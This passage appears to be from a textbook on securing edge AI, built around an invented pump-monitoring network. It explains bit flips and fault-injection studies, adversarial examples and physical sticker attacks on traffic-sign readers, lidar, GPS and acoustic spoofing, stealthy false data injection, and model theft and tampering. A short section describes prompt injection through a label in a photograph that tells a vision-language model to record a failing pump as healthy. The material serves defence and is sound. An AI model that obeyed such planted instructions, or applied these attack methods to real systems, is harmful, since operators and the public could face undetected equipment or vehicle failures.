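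Even a correct model can give wrong answers if the chip corrupts it. A bit flip is a stored 0 becoming a 1 or the reverse. Radiation, heat, ageing and low voltage can all cause one, and so can an attacker who deliberately disturbs the chip. The damage depends mainly on which bit changes. In the 8-bit example, the pump stores 0.30 as 38, or 00100110 in binary:

| Bit that flips | Stored integer | Value read back |
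|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 0.299 |
| The bit worth 1 | 39 | 0.307 |
| The bit worth 64 | 102 | 0.80 |
| The sign bit | −90 | −0.71 |

Quantisation limits the damage from a single bit flip in a parameter. A flip can change a 32-bit floating-point number much more than a quantised one, because the floating-point number includes an exponent, which sets its size as a power of two. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.30 turns it into about 10³⁸.

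An 8-bit network still has some vulnerable 32-bit numbers, because it adds up thousands of products and the running total does not fit in 8 bits. If the total is 5,000 and the bit worth about a billion flips, the total becomes about a billion. In simulations by Vinck and colleagues, bit flips in the network's 32-bit parts did more harm than the same rate of flips in its 8-bit parts.

Vinck and colleagues then tried fault-aware training, which flips random bits during training so that the network learns to tolerate them. They tested two small 8-bit networks, one for handwritten digits and one for colour photographs. With a 1% loss of accuracy allowed, the digit network tolerated over 50% more bit flips than it did without this training, and the photograph network three times as many. Neither lost accuracy when there were no faults. But these figures depend on hardware that fully protects the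 32-bit parts, and the researchers used the same number of bit flips in training and testing, a number that a company seldom knows in advance.

Another approach is to find the layers most sensitive to faults and choose where to run them. In *RAPID-DNN*, Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026) simulated five image networks, each split between two AI chips. They flipped bits in one layer at a time to see how much accuracy fell, then used a search program to balance accuracy under faults against speed and energy use. Faults in a few layers caused much of the accuracy loss. In ResNet18, faults in the first layer reduced accuracy by 39 percentage points on average, compared with 16 for the next most sensitive layer.

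Their main test gave each number a 10% chance of having one random bit flipped. The new arrangement raised average accuracy from 47.5% to 57.3%, with 2.4% more delay and 3.3% more energy. Flipping only low-value bits had almost no effect, even at the 10% rate. When 1% of numbers were affected, the gain was only 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points.

This is weak evidence for moving layers between chips. A 10% fault rate is a stress test. Debnath and colleagues also used the same number format and fault model for both chips, and they do not clearly explain why moving a layer from one to the other should make its faults less harmful. The finding that some layers need more protection is more convincing, and a company could use it on a single chip.

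### A fault that lasts until someone reloads the model

Simulations change numbers in software, but a real disturbance can also corrupt a chip's instructions or settings. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) used a small coil to send electromagnetic pulses into a commercial AI accelerator that plugs into a USB port. They tested three image networks, sending one pulse per trial either while the network was running or one second before it started. The device then classified 512 images.

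| Network and time of pulse | Accuracy within 1 point of normal | Accuracy changed by 1–50 points | Collapse until reload | Device failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, running | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50, running | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11, running | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |
| ResNet-18, idle | 175 | 0 | 47 | 34 |
| ResNet-50, idle | 138 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
| VGG-11, idle | 91 | 60 | 75 | 30 |

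In 18–31% of the 256 trials in each row, accuracy fell below 5% and stayed there until the researchers reloaded the model. The device kept returning results without reporting an error. Accuracy also collapsed when the pulse arrived while the device was idle, so checking the model only when it loads would miss the problem.

The researchers examined 22 of the collapses in detail, and in 12 the network gave the same answer for every image. If a network monitoring a pump collapsed this way, it might report "healthy" every day without anyone noticing that it had failed.

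These percentages don't estimate how often such faults happen in the field, because the researchers tested only one device and aimed at a spot where earlier tests had produced many faults. When they tried 2,750 random positions with the device idle, they saw only three clear collapses. The important result is that this kind of silent failure can happen on real hardware.

### What the defences protect, and what they cost

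The textbook chapter *Robust AI* gives rough overheads for two defences. Error correction uses 12–25% more memory bandwidth, and redundant processing uses two to three times the energy. The other overheads below are estimates for an 8-bit pump network with 80,000 parameters.

| Defence | What it protects against | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Usually repairs one wrong bit per block of memory and detects two | Errors in the calculation itself | 12–25% more memory bandwidth, and a chip that supports it |
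| Value clipping | Impossibly large intermediate results | Wrong values inside the normal range | Two stored limits per layer and two comparisons per value |
| Checksum of the model file | Almost any accidental change to the stored parameters | Errors in the calculation, and changes after the check | 4 bytes and one pass through 80 KB |
| Running the network twice on one chip | A brief error in one of the runs | Damaged parameters, which give the same wrong answer twice | Twice the inference time and energy |
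| Running it on separate chips | One faulty chip; with three, the majority answer can be used | Mistakes in the model that they share | Two or three times the hardware and energy |
| A stored test input | Damage that changes the answer to that input | Smaller damage | One extra inference per check |

Clipping would be very useful against a value of 10³⁸, but it would not catch the change from 0.30 to 0.80, because both values lie in the normal range. A checksum, a short number computed from the whole model file, would catch this change if the bit flipped in the stored model. It cannot repair the file, so the device also needs a clean copy. It also does not stop an attacker who replaces both the model and the checksum, so signed model files are needed to guard against that.

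The host computer has no standard way to read the loaded model back from the Intel accelerator and compute a checksum. Kučerák and colleagues suggest periodically classifying a few stored images and reloading the model if the answers change. They also recommend a watchdog, a timer that restarts the device if it stops responding.

The pumps have time for several defences because they make only one decision a day. The microcontroller could verify the checksum, run the network twice, and then test it on two stored inputs, one from a healthy pump and one from a failing pump. It needs both because a network that always answers "healthy" would pass a test that used only the healthy input. At 100 milliseconds per inference, these checks add about a third of a second a day. Running everything twice would take much more computation on a camera that analyses 30 images a second, but the camera could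 still check a stored image once a minute.

### A release test

Before release, the company should run the same recordings through the original model on an ordinary computer and through the compressed model on a real pump device, using the original as the reference. For a fair comparison, the engineer sends the device raw vibration readings so that it has to compute the features itself.

Recordings with scores near the alarm threshold are the most useful for checking a conversion, since small differences can change the model's answers on them. Rane selected the 200 training images for which the original model's top two classes had the closest probabilities. In each of the 40 image-model conversions with a flip rate of 0.5% or more, the answer changed on at least one of these images. With 200 random images, the test caught 95% of these conversions. The test produced no false alarms on conversions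 that matched the original exactly, but this was almost certain.

A single changed answer should not automatically block a quantised model, because quantisation often changes a few close decisions. It should make an engineer look for the cause. For the pumps, the test could go as follows:

1. Save the exact model file, the converter version and the sample inputs used for quantisation.
2. Choose the 200 training recordings with scores closest to the threshold. Add the 3,000 healthy recordings and 59 of each type of failure from the requirements, along with recordings that contain sensor faults.
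3. Run them on the reference and on one device from each hardware generation. Use a cable, because 200 raw recordings take up about 20 MB, far too much for the pumps' radio.
4. Count flips from "failing" to "healthy" separately from flips the other way. Reject the version if it breaks either error limit, even if its overall accuracy has not changed.
5. Put a device and a trusted vibration sensor on the same shaking table. Replayed recordings bypass the device's own sensor, so they cannot reveal a wrong sampling rate or a loose mounting.

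If the outputs differ, comparing them stage by stage usually narrows down the cause. Qiu and colleagues did this for each layer by dividing the root-mean-square difference by the range of the layer's outputs. In their faulty phone network, the error jumped at the layer with the broken routine. The same method works for the pumps:

| First large difference | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
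| Features | Wrong units, sampling rate or order of the axes | Compare the preparation code on one short recording |
| Input to the first layer | Wrong scale or range | Compare the scale in the model file with the one in the device software |
| One later layer | A faulty routine or too narrow a range | Run that layer with 32-bit numbers, or with a slower reference routine |
| Final score only | Software that reads the stored integer as a probability | Multiply by the output scale |
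| No single layer, but a gradual increase | Ordinary rounding | Use more scales, or more bits for the most sensitive layers |

In Khan and Tiwari's model, one common 8-bit method changed 30% of the answers, but applying the last remedy, by keeping a single type of layer at 32 bits, reduced this to 2.9%. After any such change, the company has to rerun the whole release test, and it should still send the new version to a few pumps before the rest.

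## Inputs made to deceive the model

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a model err. The change can be much smaller than an ordinary fault because an attacker can look for the model's weak points, while sensor faults and bit flips are accidental and most of them miss those points.

### How small changes add up

To build one, the attacker starts with an input *x* whose right answer is *y* and searches for the most harmful small change δ:

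maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here *f* is the model, *L* is the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest change the attacker allows. The attacker adjusts the input to make the loss large, without changing the model's parameters.

Suppose the pump's network were a weighted sum of 20 features, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, with weights of 0.5 or −0.5. Changing every feature by 0.1 in whichever direction lowers the sum reduces it by 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift the sum by √20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.22. If a logistic function turns the sum into a probability, a reduction of 1 can lower a score from 0.65 to 0.41 and cancel the alarm. A photograph contains over 100,000 numbers, so much smaller changes to each can produce the same shift.

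The attacker computes the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each input value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the total change back within a set limit.

GuardAI, a three-year EU project on protecting edge AI that began in October 2024, tested two attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), on a classifier of small photographs. The classifier was right on 93.8% of normal images, 12.5% of those altered with FGSM and none of those altered with PGD (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026, *D2.2*). However, the attacker in such tests usually knows the whole model and can change every pixel.

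### From a file to a physical object

A printed pattern has to work from many distances and angles, and in different light. Attackers handle this by simulating those conditions and choosing the pattern *p* that does most harm on average:

maximise the average of *L*(*f*(*T*(*x*, *p*)), *y*) over *p*

Each *T* places the pattern in the scene under different conditions. This method is called expectation over transformation. The pattern now usually has to be small rather than faint, so a sticker can be bright and obvious as long as it covers only part of a sign.

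An attacker who does not know the model often designs the pattern on a substitute model. The pattern sometimes also deceives the target model, because networks trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses.

*ATLAS* (2026) and other recent benchmarks focus on lidar, but the first road tests used printed signs. *Rogue Signs* (2018) describes driving towards 30-inch posters at about 10 mph with a camera behind the windscreen. In the frames where the software detected an altered traffic sign, it gave the attacker's chosen answer 95.7% of the time. The rate for an altered logo was 56.6%. The software was a research system, but *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then reported consistent success against a commercial system in real driving.

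Some "adversarial" patches may work simply by covering up objects, which are often only a few pixels wide in drone images. GuardAI pasted patches onto objects in such images and measured average precision, a detection score with a maximum of 1. A random pattern lowered the score from 0.993 to 0.178, but a plain grey square of the same size, which had not been optimised to deceive a network, lowered it to 0.165.

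### Research results against commercial cars

The best evidence on road signs comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The researchers tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024, without revealing which results belonged to which model. They used stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They reproduced three published attack methods and designed stickers with each method on two substitute AI models. With five pairings of car and sign, this made 30 combinations, each tried three times.

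Every attempt failed in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign reader. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar research models in the original papers.

Part of the explanation may be that cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted on the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could read it. To make a false sign appear, it has to work only once. If the car has *m* separate chances to read the sign and the attack succeeds with probability *x* each time, then

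chance of hiding a real sign = *x*^*m*

chance of showing a false sign = 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*

With *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, these are 3% and 97%. Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to their own measurements of the three attacks on research models:

| Attack | Known model: images fooled | Known model: sign hidden throughout | Unknown models: images fooled | Unknown models: sign hidden throughout |
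|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The formula probably exaggerates the difference because it treats successive attempts as independent, but a sticker that fools the car at 20 metres is likely to fool it at 19 metres too. Memory also can't explain every failed attack, because the one car that did not remember signs resisted all six stickers, and the car that was fooled did remember them.

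Researchers who consider the threat serious have good replies to the low success rate. Two stickers worked every time on a commercially available car. An attacker could buy the same model, try stickers in private until one worked, and then use it against every car of that model. The tests also left out false signs, which should be easier to produce. By the same formula, the SIB method would make unknown models detect a false stop sign 64% of the time. The test cars moved at only 5 mph, so they had more time to read each sign than they would at 30 mph. Three failures in three attempts are also weak evidence, because that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%.

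Sceptics reply that most published success rates count images, whereas drivers care whether the car shows the right sign in time. Even a sign hidden from the car does not necessarily cause an accident, because the driver can still see it. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, found a similar gap in testing, with only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning tested on systems that combine several sensors.

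There is good evidence that a sticker can reliably fool a particular product, but little that one can fool cars in general. A manufacturer should therefore test its own system rather than rely on the 6.7% average. Wang and colleagues reported their findings to the makers of all four cars.

### False signals to lidar, satellite receivers and microphones

Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. An attacker with a laser can send pulses that look like reflections, adding false points or masking real ones. According to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), the strongest earlier attack could corrupt 99% of the points across an 83° field of view, about 7,000 points. Another attack could remove almost all points across 80°.

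The effect on a vehicle depends on where the false points appear. Zhang and colleagues consider it difficult to fake an object within 5 metres of a modern lidar, which makes it hard to trigger emergency braking directly. A moving false object further away may be more practical. The car's software tracks it, predicts that it will cross the car's path, and brakes. The attacker has to maintain the false object over many scans. Newer lidars also vary the timing of their pulses or mark them, which makes false pulses easier to reject.

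*ATLAS* is a benchmark for testing defences against such attacks, with more than 460,000 lidar scans from 195 drives of about 20 seconds each. Its attacks add between 100 and 1,000 false points or remove points across sectors of different widths. Because the attacks are simulated, the benchmark can show how a detector responds to false points but not how often an attacker would succeed in producing them.

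Robots also use lidar to work out where they are, by matching each scan with earlier ones. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) shaped and timed false points to mislead this matching. Their attack worked better than earlier ones in city streets and indoors, where the many real landmarks had offered some protection.

Satellite positioning can also be deceived, because a receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of weak radio signals, and an attacker can transmit stronger imitations. In a "carry-off" attack, the false signals first match the real ones and then gradually pull the position away, which avoids a suspicious jump. Pikoulis and colleagues cite displacements of 5 to 15 metres or more without triggering standard checks. Zhang and colleagues note that the attacker's precision is often limited to metres, and that vehicles usually combine satellite positions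 with other sensors.

Sound can disturb sensors that contain tiny moving parts. At the right frequency, it makes an accelerometer register motion that is not there. The pumps' vibration sensors are often accelerometers, so this attack could affect them, but the attacker has to be close, and the sensor's mounting and casing affect the result. Microphones can also respond to ultrasound. Their electronics slightly distort strong signals, which can turn a command carried on ultrasound back into an ordinary speech signal inside the device. In 2017, researchers at Zhejiang University used this effect to give inaudible commands to several voice assistants, including Siri and Alexa, in an attack called DolphinAttack.

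These attacks need equipment, access and often knowledge of the exact sensor, so they are a greater concern for vehicles and drones than for a typical pump. An attacker standing next to a pump could disrupt its readings more easily by loosening the sensor.

### False values that pass the checks

In false data injection, an attacker who controls the data stream changes readings as they pass from the sensor to the model. The attacker doesn't have to alter the model or use physical tools such as a laser or a sticker. Sen and Dasgupta count false readings that mislead predictive maintenance as one of the risks.

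Checks based on agreement have a mathematical blind spot. Suppose the readings *z* depend on the true state *x* through *z* = *Hx* + noise, where *H* describes how each sensor responds. A check estimates the state as *x̂* and examines the residual *z* − *Hx̂*. If the attacker adds *Hc* to the readings, a standard least-squares estimate moves to *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

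The residual has not changed, however large *c* is.

For the pump's two temperature sensors, this means subtracting the same amount from both readings. Suppose a bearing heats up from 50 °C to 80 °C at 3 °C a minute. The attacker subtracts 3 °C more each minute, so both readings stay near 50 °C. They agree with each other, stay in range and never jump. An attacker who controls only one sensor can alter its readings much less, because the daily comparison described earlier raises an alarm once the two sensors' averages differ by about 0.43 °C.

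Adding more rules for the same two readings does not help much. The company needs a measurement that the attacker does not control, such as the motor's electricity use from a separate meter or its temperature from a technician's thermometer. Cryptographic protection can stop someone from altering a message on its way to the cloud, but not from altering a reading before the device signs it.

### Instructions hidden in text or images

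Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides or places instructions in the data a model processes. This can work because the model receives instructions and data in the same form. Suppose a technician photographs pumps with a tablet, and a vision-language model, which accepts images and text, uses the photographs to fill in inspection reports. Someone sticks a label on a pump with an instruction to record it as healthy. The model processes the words on the label along with the company's instructions. It may have learned to ignore such labels, but nothing in its design guarantees that it will.

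The hidden instruction does not have to be readable. An attacker who knows the model can use the same kind of optimisation as before, this time choosing a change to the image that makes a particular response more likely:

maximise the probability of *y\** given the instructions and *x* + δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here *y\** is the response the attacker wants. A filter that looks for suspicious words would miss this version.

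Attackers can mislead a robot just by placing signs with written commands where its camera will see them. Luis Burbano and colleagues published one such attack, CHAI, in 2025. They tested it on models for drone landing, driving and aerial tracking, as well as on a real robotic vehicle, and it outperformed earlier attacks.

A model running on an offline tablet cannot immediately send stolen data to an attacker, but no central service monitors it for attacks either. The damage depends mostly on what the model is allowed to do. If it can only draft a report, a person may notice the mistake. If it can also close alarms, one deceptive label could make it close the alarm on a failing pump. A separate program should therefore enforce the model's permissions, because the model has to interpret an instruction to "ignore text in photographs" like any other text and may not follow it.

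### Adversarial training and input filters

Adversarial training is the "worst-case training" from the sensor-fault tests. Aleksander Madry and colleagues described it in 2017 as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum adjusts the parameters θ to withstand it. If each attack takes ten gradient steps, training needs about 11 times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training. The finished network is no larger or slower, which is a major advantage on a small device. In the sensor-fault tests, though, training this way sometimes made the network much less accurate on clean data.

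An input filter is meant to remove the attack before the input reaches the model. GuardAI's VisionGuard adds noise to the input to mask the attack, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic images. Ordinary diffusion filters may take 1,000 steps, but VisionGuard can skip most of them and use as few as 30. A smaller "distilled" version imitates the larger network.

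This table shows GuardAI's results on small photographs. The times are for a Jetson Xavier NX, a compact computer with a graphics processor. CW is an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the model.

| Defence | Normal images | FGSM | PGD | CW | Filter time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | None |
| Adversarial training | 86.0% | 60.1% | 54.2% | 7.2% | None |
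| Ordinary diffusion filter | 87.2% | 78.6% | 83.1% | 85.8% | 4.70 s |
| VisionGuard | 89.8% | 68.5% | 82.4% | 88.2% | 0.22 s |
| Distilled VisionGuard | 80.6% | 51.2% | 63.6% | 75.7% | 0.14 s |

Adversarial training helped against PGD but barely against CW, probably because the two attacks use different measures of the size of a change. A company that trains its model against one kind of attack can't assume the model is protected from another.

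The filters look better, but they are slower and can reduce accuracy on normal images. With larger photographs of faces, VisionGuard took 7.6 seconds per image and the distilled version took 3.1. On aerial photographs, VisionGuard raised accuracy under PGD attacks from zero to 63.0% but lowered accuracy on normal images from 87.1% to 70.9%, so an operator who seldom faces attacks would lose more accuracy than they gained.

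Other filters are much lighter. GuardAI's LightPure weakens faint, fine detail in a camera image and uses a small network to restore useful edges. It processes about 17 images a second and adds less than 0.5% to the parameter count of the driving model it protects. A related filter for lidar ran on a demonstration car.

For stickers, the project developed SaliSAM, which finds the region with an unusually strong influence on the model, cuts it out and fills the gap. With one sticker per image, it recovered 86% of successfully attacked images in a pedestrian dataset and 56% in a more varied one, compared with 78% and 46% for an existing method. However, it also spoiled the predictions for 1.0% and 2.4% of clean images, more than the existing method did. At a 1% rate, a camera taking ten images a second would lose about six good predictions a minute.

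### GuardAI's attack detectors

An attack detector leaves the input unchanged and warns that the model's answer may be wrong. One GuardAI method compares the results of two tasks on the same image. Suppose an object detector draws a box around a car, and a second model labels each pixel. If most pixels in the box are labelled "road", at least one of the results is wrong. Pikoulis and colleagues report that attacks often reduced this agreement even when object-detection accuracy stayed fairly high, but they don't report what share of attacks the method catches. They also leave the most important test, an attack designed to fool both tasks consistently, for future work.

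Another detector, called C-EDL, makes several altered copies of an input that should all have the same answer. It runs the trained network on each and measures how much the results conflict. The network expresses its confidence as an amount of evidence, and

uncertainty = number of classes / total evidence

With ten classes and total evidence of 100, uncertainty is 0.1. If the copies conflict, C-EDL scales the evidence down. Reducing it to 20 raises uncertainty to 0.5, and the device can then refuse to answer.

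GuardAI tested this on handwritten digits. Under the strongest PGD attacks, the standard version accepted more than 60% of attacked inputs, while C-EDL accepted fewer than 20%. GUIDE, a related method, adds a small network that learns from increasingly noisy images when to be uncertain. Given a random attacked input and a random normal one, GUIDE usually has a better than 90% chance of assigning higher uncertainty to the attacked one. These results are promising, but they come from easy images and are weak evidence of how the methods would perform on pumps or traffic.

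The project also proposes comparing short fingerprints of images, which change little when an image is compressed but more when the scene changes. The experimental design pairs each altered image with a clean original. A camera on a moving car has no such original, so this check would suit a fixed camera better.

### Agreement between sensors

An attack on one kind of sensor often leaves another unaffected. For example, a laser that removes a car from the lidar data does not remove it from the camera image. Designers still have to decide what the system should do when the sensors disagree.

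Suppose an attacker can fool the camera 20% of the time and, independently, the lidar 20% of the time, whether the aim is to hide a real object or create a false one.

| Rule | Real object hidden | False object accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept an object if either sensor reports it | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% |
| Accept it only if both report it | 36% | 4% |

Neither rule is better in general, as with combining data checks. Mirrors make the problem harder. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes using them to make lidar detect objects that do not appear in the camera image, or to hide real objects. Looking for forged pulses will not help because the laser reflections are genuine.

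GuardAI tested combining an ordinary camera with an infrared one to detect vehicles in images taken from drones. Under artificial noise, the ordinary camera's detector found 60% of the vehicles, infrared found 91% and the combination found 93%. However, only 52% of the combination's detections were correct, compared with 66% for infrared alone, because the combination kept detections made by only one camera, including many wrong ones. A patch optimised against both cameras at once also defeated the combination, although it affected infrared somewhat less.

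Checking one sensor against another works better when the second is hard for an attacker to influence. Nagata and colleagues compare lidar positions with motion estimated from inertial sensors, which a laser does not affect. They report that this detects their own attack and reduces the resulting position error. Inertial estimates drift over time, so they are more useful for detecting sudden disagreements than for replacing lidar on a long journey.

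GuardAI matches a drone's camera view with satellite photographs to correct a false position. In three examples, the position error fell from 7.5 metres to 5.6, from 7.3 to 0.9 and from 8.7 to 3.3. The test used random errors of up to 10 metres, not a real spoofing attack. The system uses the reported position to choose which satellite photograph to load, so an attacker who slowly moves that position far enough could make it load the wrong one.

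### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is an unusual defence because it has a mathematical guarantee. The device adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input cannot much alter how often each answer appears, because the noisy copies of the original and altered inputs are so similar.

Suppose the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the top answer wins at least a share *p* of the vote. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that a change of length *r* can reduce this share to no less than

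Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The top answer is safe while this stays above one half, which gives the guaranteed radius:

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, *R* = 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. The device can only estimate *p* by sampling, so it uses a lower bound. If the model gives the same answer for 996 of 1,000 noisy copies, *p* is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. At 20 milliseconds per pass, the 1,000 passes take 20 seconds.

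Fewer passes give a smaller radius, even if every copy agrees:

| Passes | Time | Lower bound on *p*, if all agree | Guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 s | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 2 s | 0.970 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 20 s | 0.997 | 0.69 |

A radius of 0.58 is useful for the pump because the attack that changed 20 features by 0.1 each has a length of only 0.1 × √20 = 0.45, so it could not change the smoothed answer. The pump could run 1,000 passes in a day, but they would use as much inference energy as almost three years of normal operation. The network must also remain accurate on noisy inputs, which usually requires training it with noise.

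Twenty seconds is too long for a car, which at 25 mph would travel more than 220 metres before getting an answer. The guarantee also covers only very small changes to images. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of length 0.58 spread evenly across them alters each by 0.0015 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than half of one brightness step. A sticker that covers 50 × 50 pixels and changes each value by 0.5 has a length of 43, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

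### Attacks designed for the defence

A defence can look strong because the test attack was aimed at something else. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. If a filter *g* cleans the input and a detector *D* raises an alarm above a threshold τ, the attacker solves

maximise *L*(*f*(*g*(*x* + δ)), *y*) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and *D*(*x* + δ) < τ

This is harder than attacking the model alone, but it is what a well-informed attacker would do. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine newly published defences and found that seven relied on hiding or distorting the gradient. They broke six of those completely and one partly. The models were still vulnerable, but the original attacks could no longer reliably use the gradient to find inputs that would deceive them.

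GuardAI's results contain a warning sign of this kind. PGD is normally stronger than FGSM because it takes more steps, and it was stronger against the undefended model and the adversarially trained one. But it was weaker than FGSM against all three diffusion filters, so PGD may have missed harmful changes to the input.

Pikoulis and colleagues ran one adaptive test, using an attack that approximates the gradient through the filter. VisionGuard kept 78.4% accuracy on a face-photograph task, compared with 55.7% for the ordinary diffusion filter. But they attribute the improvement to masked gradients, which made the approximation ineffective, so a better attack is worth trying. The Square attack, which uses only the model's outputs and not its gradients, left accuracy on the small photographs at 86.8%. This is better evidence of robustness, provided the attack could query the filter and the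 classifier together.

To test a defence fairly, the tester gives the attacker full knowledge of it, tries several kinds of attack and raises the limit on changes to the input until the model fails. If accuracy stays high even when the attacker may replace the whole image, the test is broken. Of these defences, only randomised smoothing has a guarantee that holds against every attack within the radius.

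### What fits on a small device

The costs below are estimates for the same 80,000-parameter pump network, at up to 100 milliseconds per inference.

| Defence | Extra cost for the invented pumps | Suitable place |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None after training, but possibly more errors on normal data | Microcontroller |
| Five altered copies, as in C-EDL | About half a second a day, and a network trained to report evidence | Microcontroller |
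| Randomised smoothing with 100 passes | 2 to 10 seconds a day | Microcontroller, if the battery allows it |
| Distilled diffusion filter | 4.4 million parameters, about 55 times the size of the pump network | Gateway with a graphics processor |
| Independent measurement, such as motor power | A meter and its installation | Gateway, which can compare it with the pump's messages |

The independent measurement is probably the best protection to buy first, because it also detects ordinary sensor faults. Adversarial training is worth testing next, but only if the new network still meets the limit of 0.1% false alarms. Image filters make more sense for a roadside camera or a drone, which may already have a suitable processor.

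## Protecting the model and software on the device

Someone who can open a pump's case may be able to copy the model, read stored data and keys, or change the model so that it misses failures while the daily messages still look normal. These attacks do not require a deceptive input.

The theft of an 80,000-parameter network may not be a disaster in itself, but having a copy makes other attacks easier. In the road-sign tests, all three kinds of sticker fooled a model in more images when the attacker knew the model. Stolen keys are worse if the pumps share them. A changed model is probably the hardest to notice. The last layer of a network usually adds a constant before turning the result into a probability, and an attacker who lowered that constant far enough would keep every score below the alarm threshold.

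### How exposed models are

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores. They found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone, and 41% of these did not encrypt their models. The researchers also ran apps with encrypted models, waited for each app to decrypt its model, and copied the model from memory, which worked for 66% of the apps they tried. Suppliers often sell one model to many app makers, so 18 extracted models affected 347 apps.

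The method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models in a pilot for *THEMIS* (2025), partly because some apps used unfamiliar decryption routines. But a phone has to decrypt a model before running it, so encrypting the stored file can only delay a thief who controls the phone. Some models are easier to recover. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) describes how analysing the files of an Android component that detects sensitive images was enough to recover its model.

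Apple's built-in models are also often readable. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files from Apple's systems for phones, tablets, televisions and computers, and counted 368 with unencrypted parameters. The true number may be somewhat lower, because 43 of the 281 data blocks that looked like raw parameters were classified that way only from samples in which every value was the same.

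A changed model is a problem whether or not Apple considers its parameters secret. On a jailbroken virtual iPhone, which lacks Apple's usual restrictions, the researchers altered 16 bytes of a model that chooses between grouping events and showing the latest ones. The model then switched its answer on seven of eight test inputs and gave a 50/50 tie on the other. They found no check on the model's contents when the system loaded it. The phone checks its system files at startup, and a reboot restored the original model. On a normal iPhone, even an intruder with full administrator rights could not have made this edit. The researchers did not report this finding to Apple, which had declined their three reports on other flaws because none crossed a security boundary.

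A model's details can also leak while it runs, because a chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions depend slightly on the numbers it processes. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used measurements taken close to a graphics chip to extract model parameters from the units that do most of its AI arithmetic. They could still detect emissions 100 cm away through glass, though detecting emissions falls far short of copying a model at that distance. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), which proposes protection for Google's Edge TPU chips, cites an attack that extracts a model's design settings.

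Copying a whole model from such measurements is much harder. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, simulated an ideal attacker with noise-free power measurements. The attacker needed fewer than ten measurements to recover a key from AES, a standard encryption method, but 5,000 to make an approximate copy of an eight-layer image network and 20,000 for an 11-layer one. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 were not enough. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million measurements.

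At 100 milliseconds per inference, a thief could collect ten million measurements from a stolen pump in 12 days, so the time required would not stop someone patient. Floating-point arithmetic also makes the model harder to copy, and an 8-bit network on a simple microcontroller might be easier. Still, readable files and decrypted copies in memory are more urgent problems for most companies.

### The chain of protection from startup

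When a pump starts, secure boot begins with a hardware root of trust, which is a small program and a key that later software cannot change. This program checks the digital signature on the next program before running it. Each program then does the same for the next until the pump's own software is running, so each check depends on the one before it. Only the holder of a private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

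The pump's software should then check the model in the same way. The Apple example shows why the model needs a separate check. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends signing models and configuration files and checking the signatures before loading them. This would also protect the pumps' alarm threshold.

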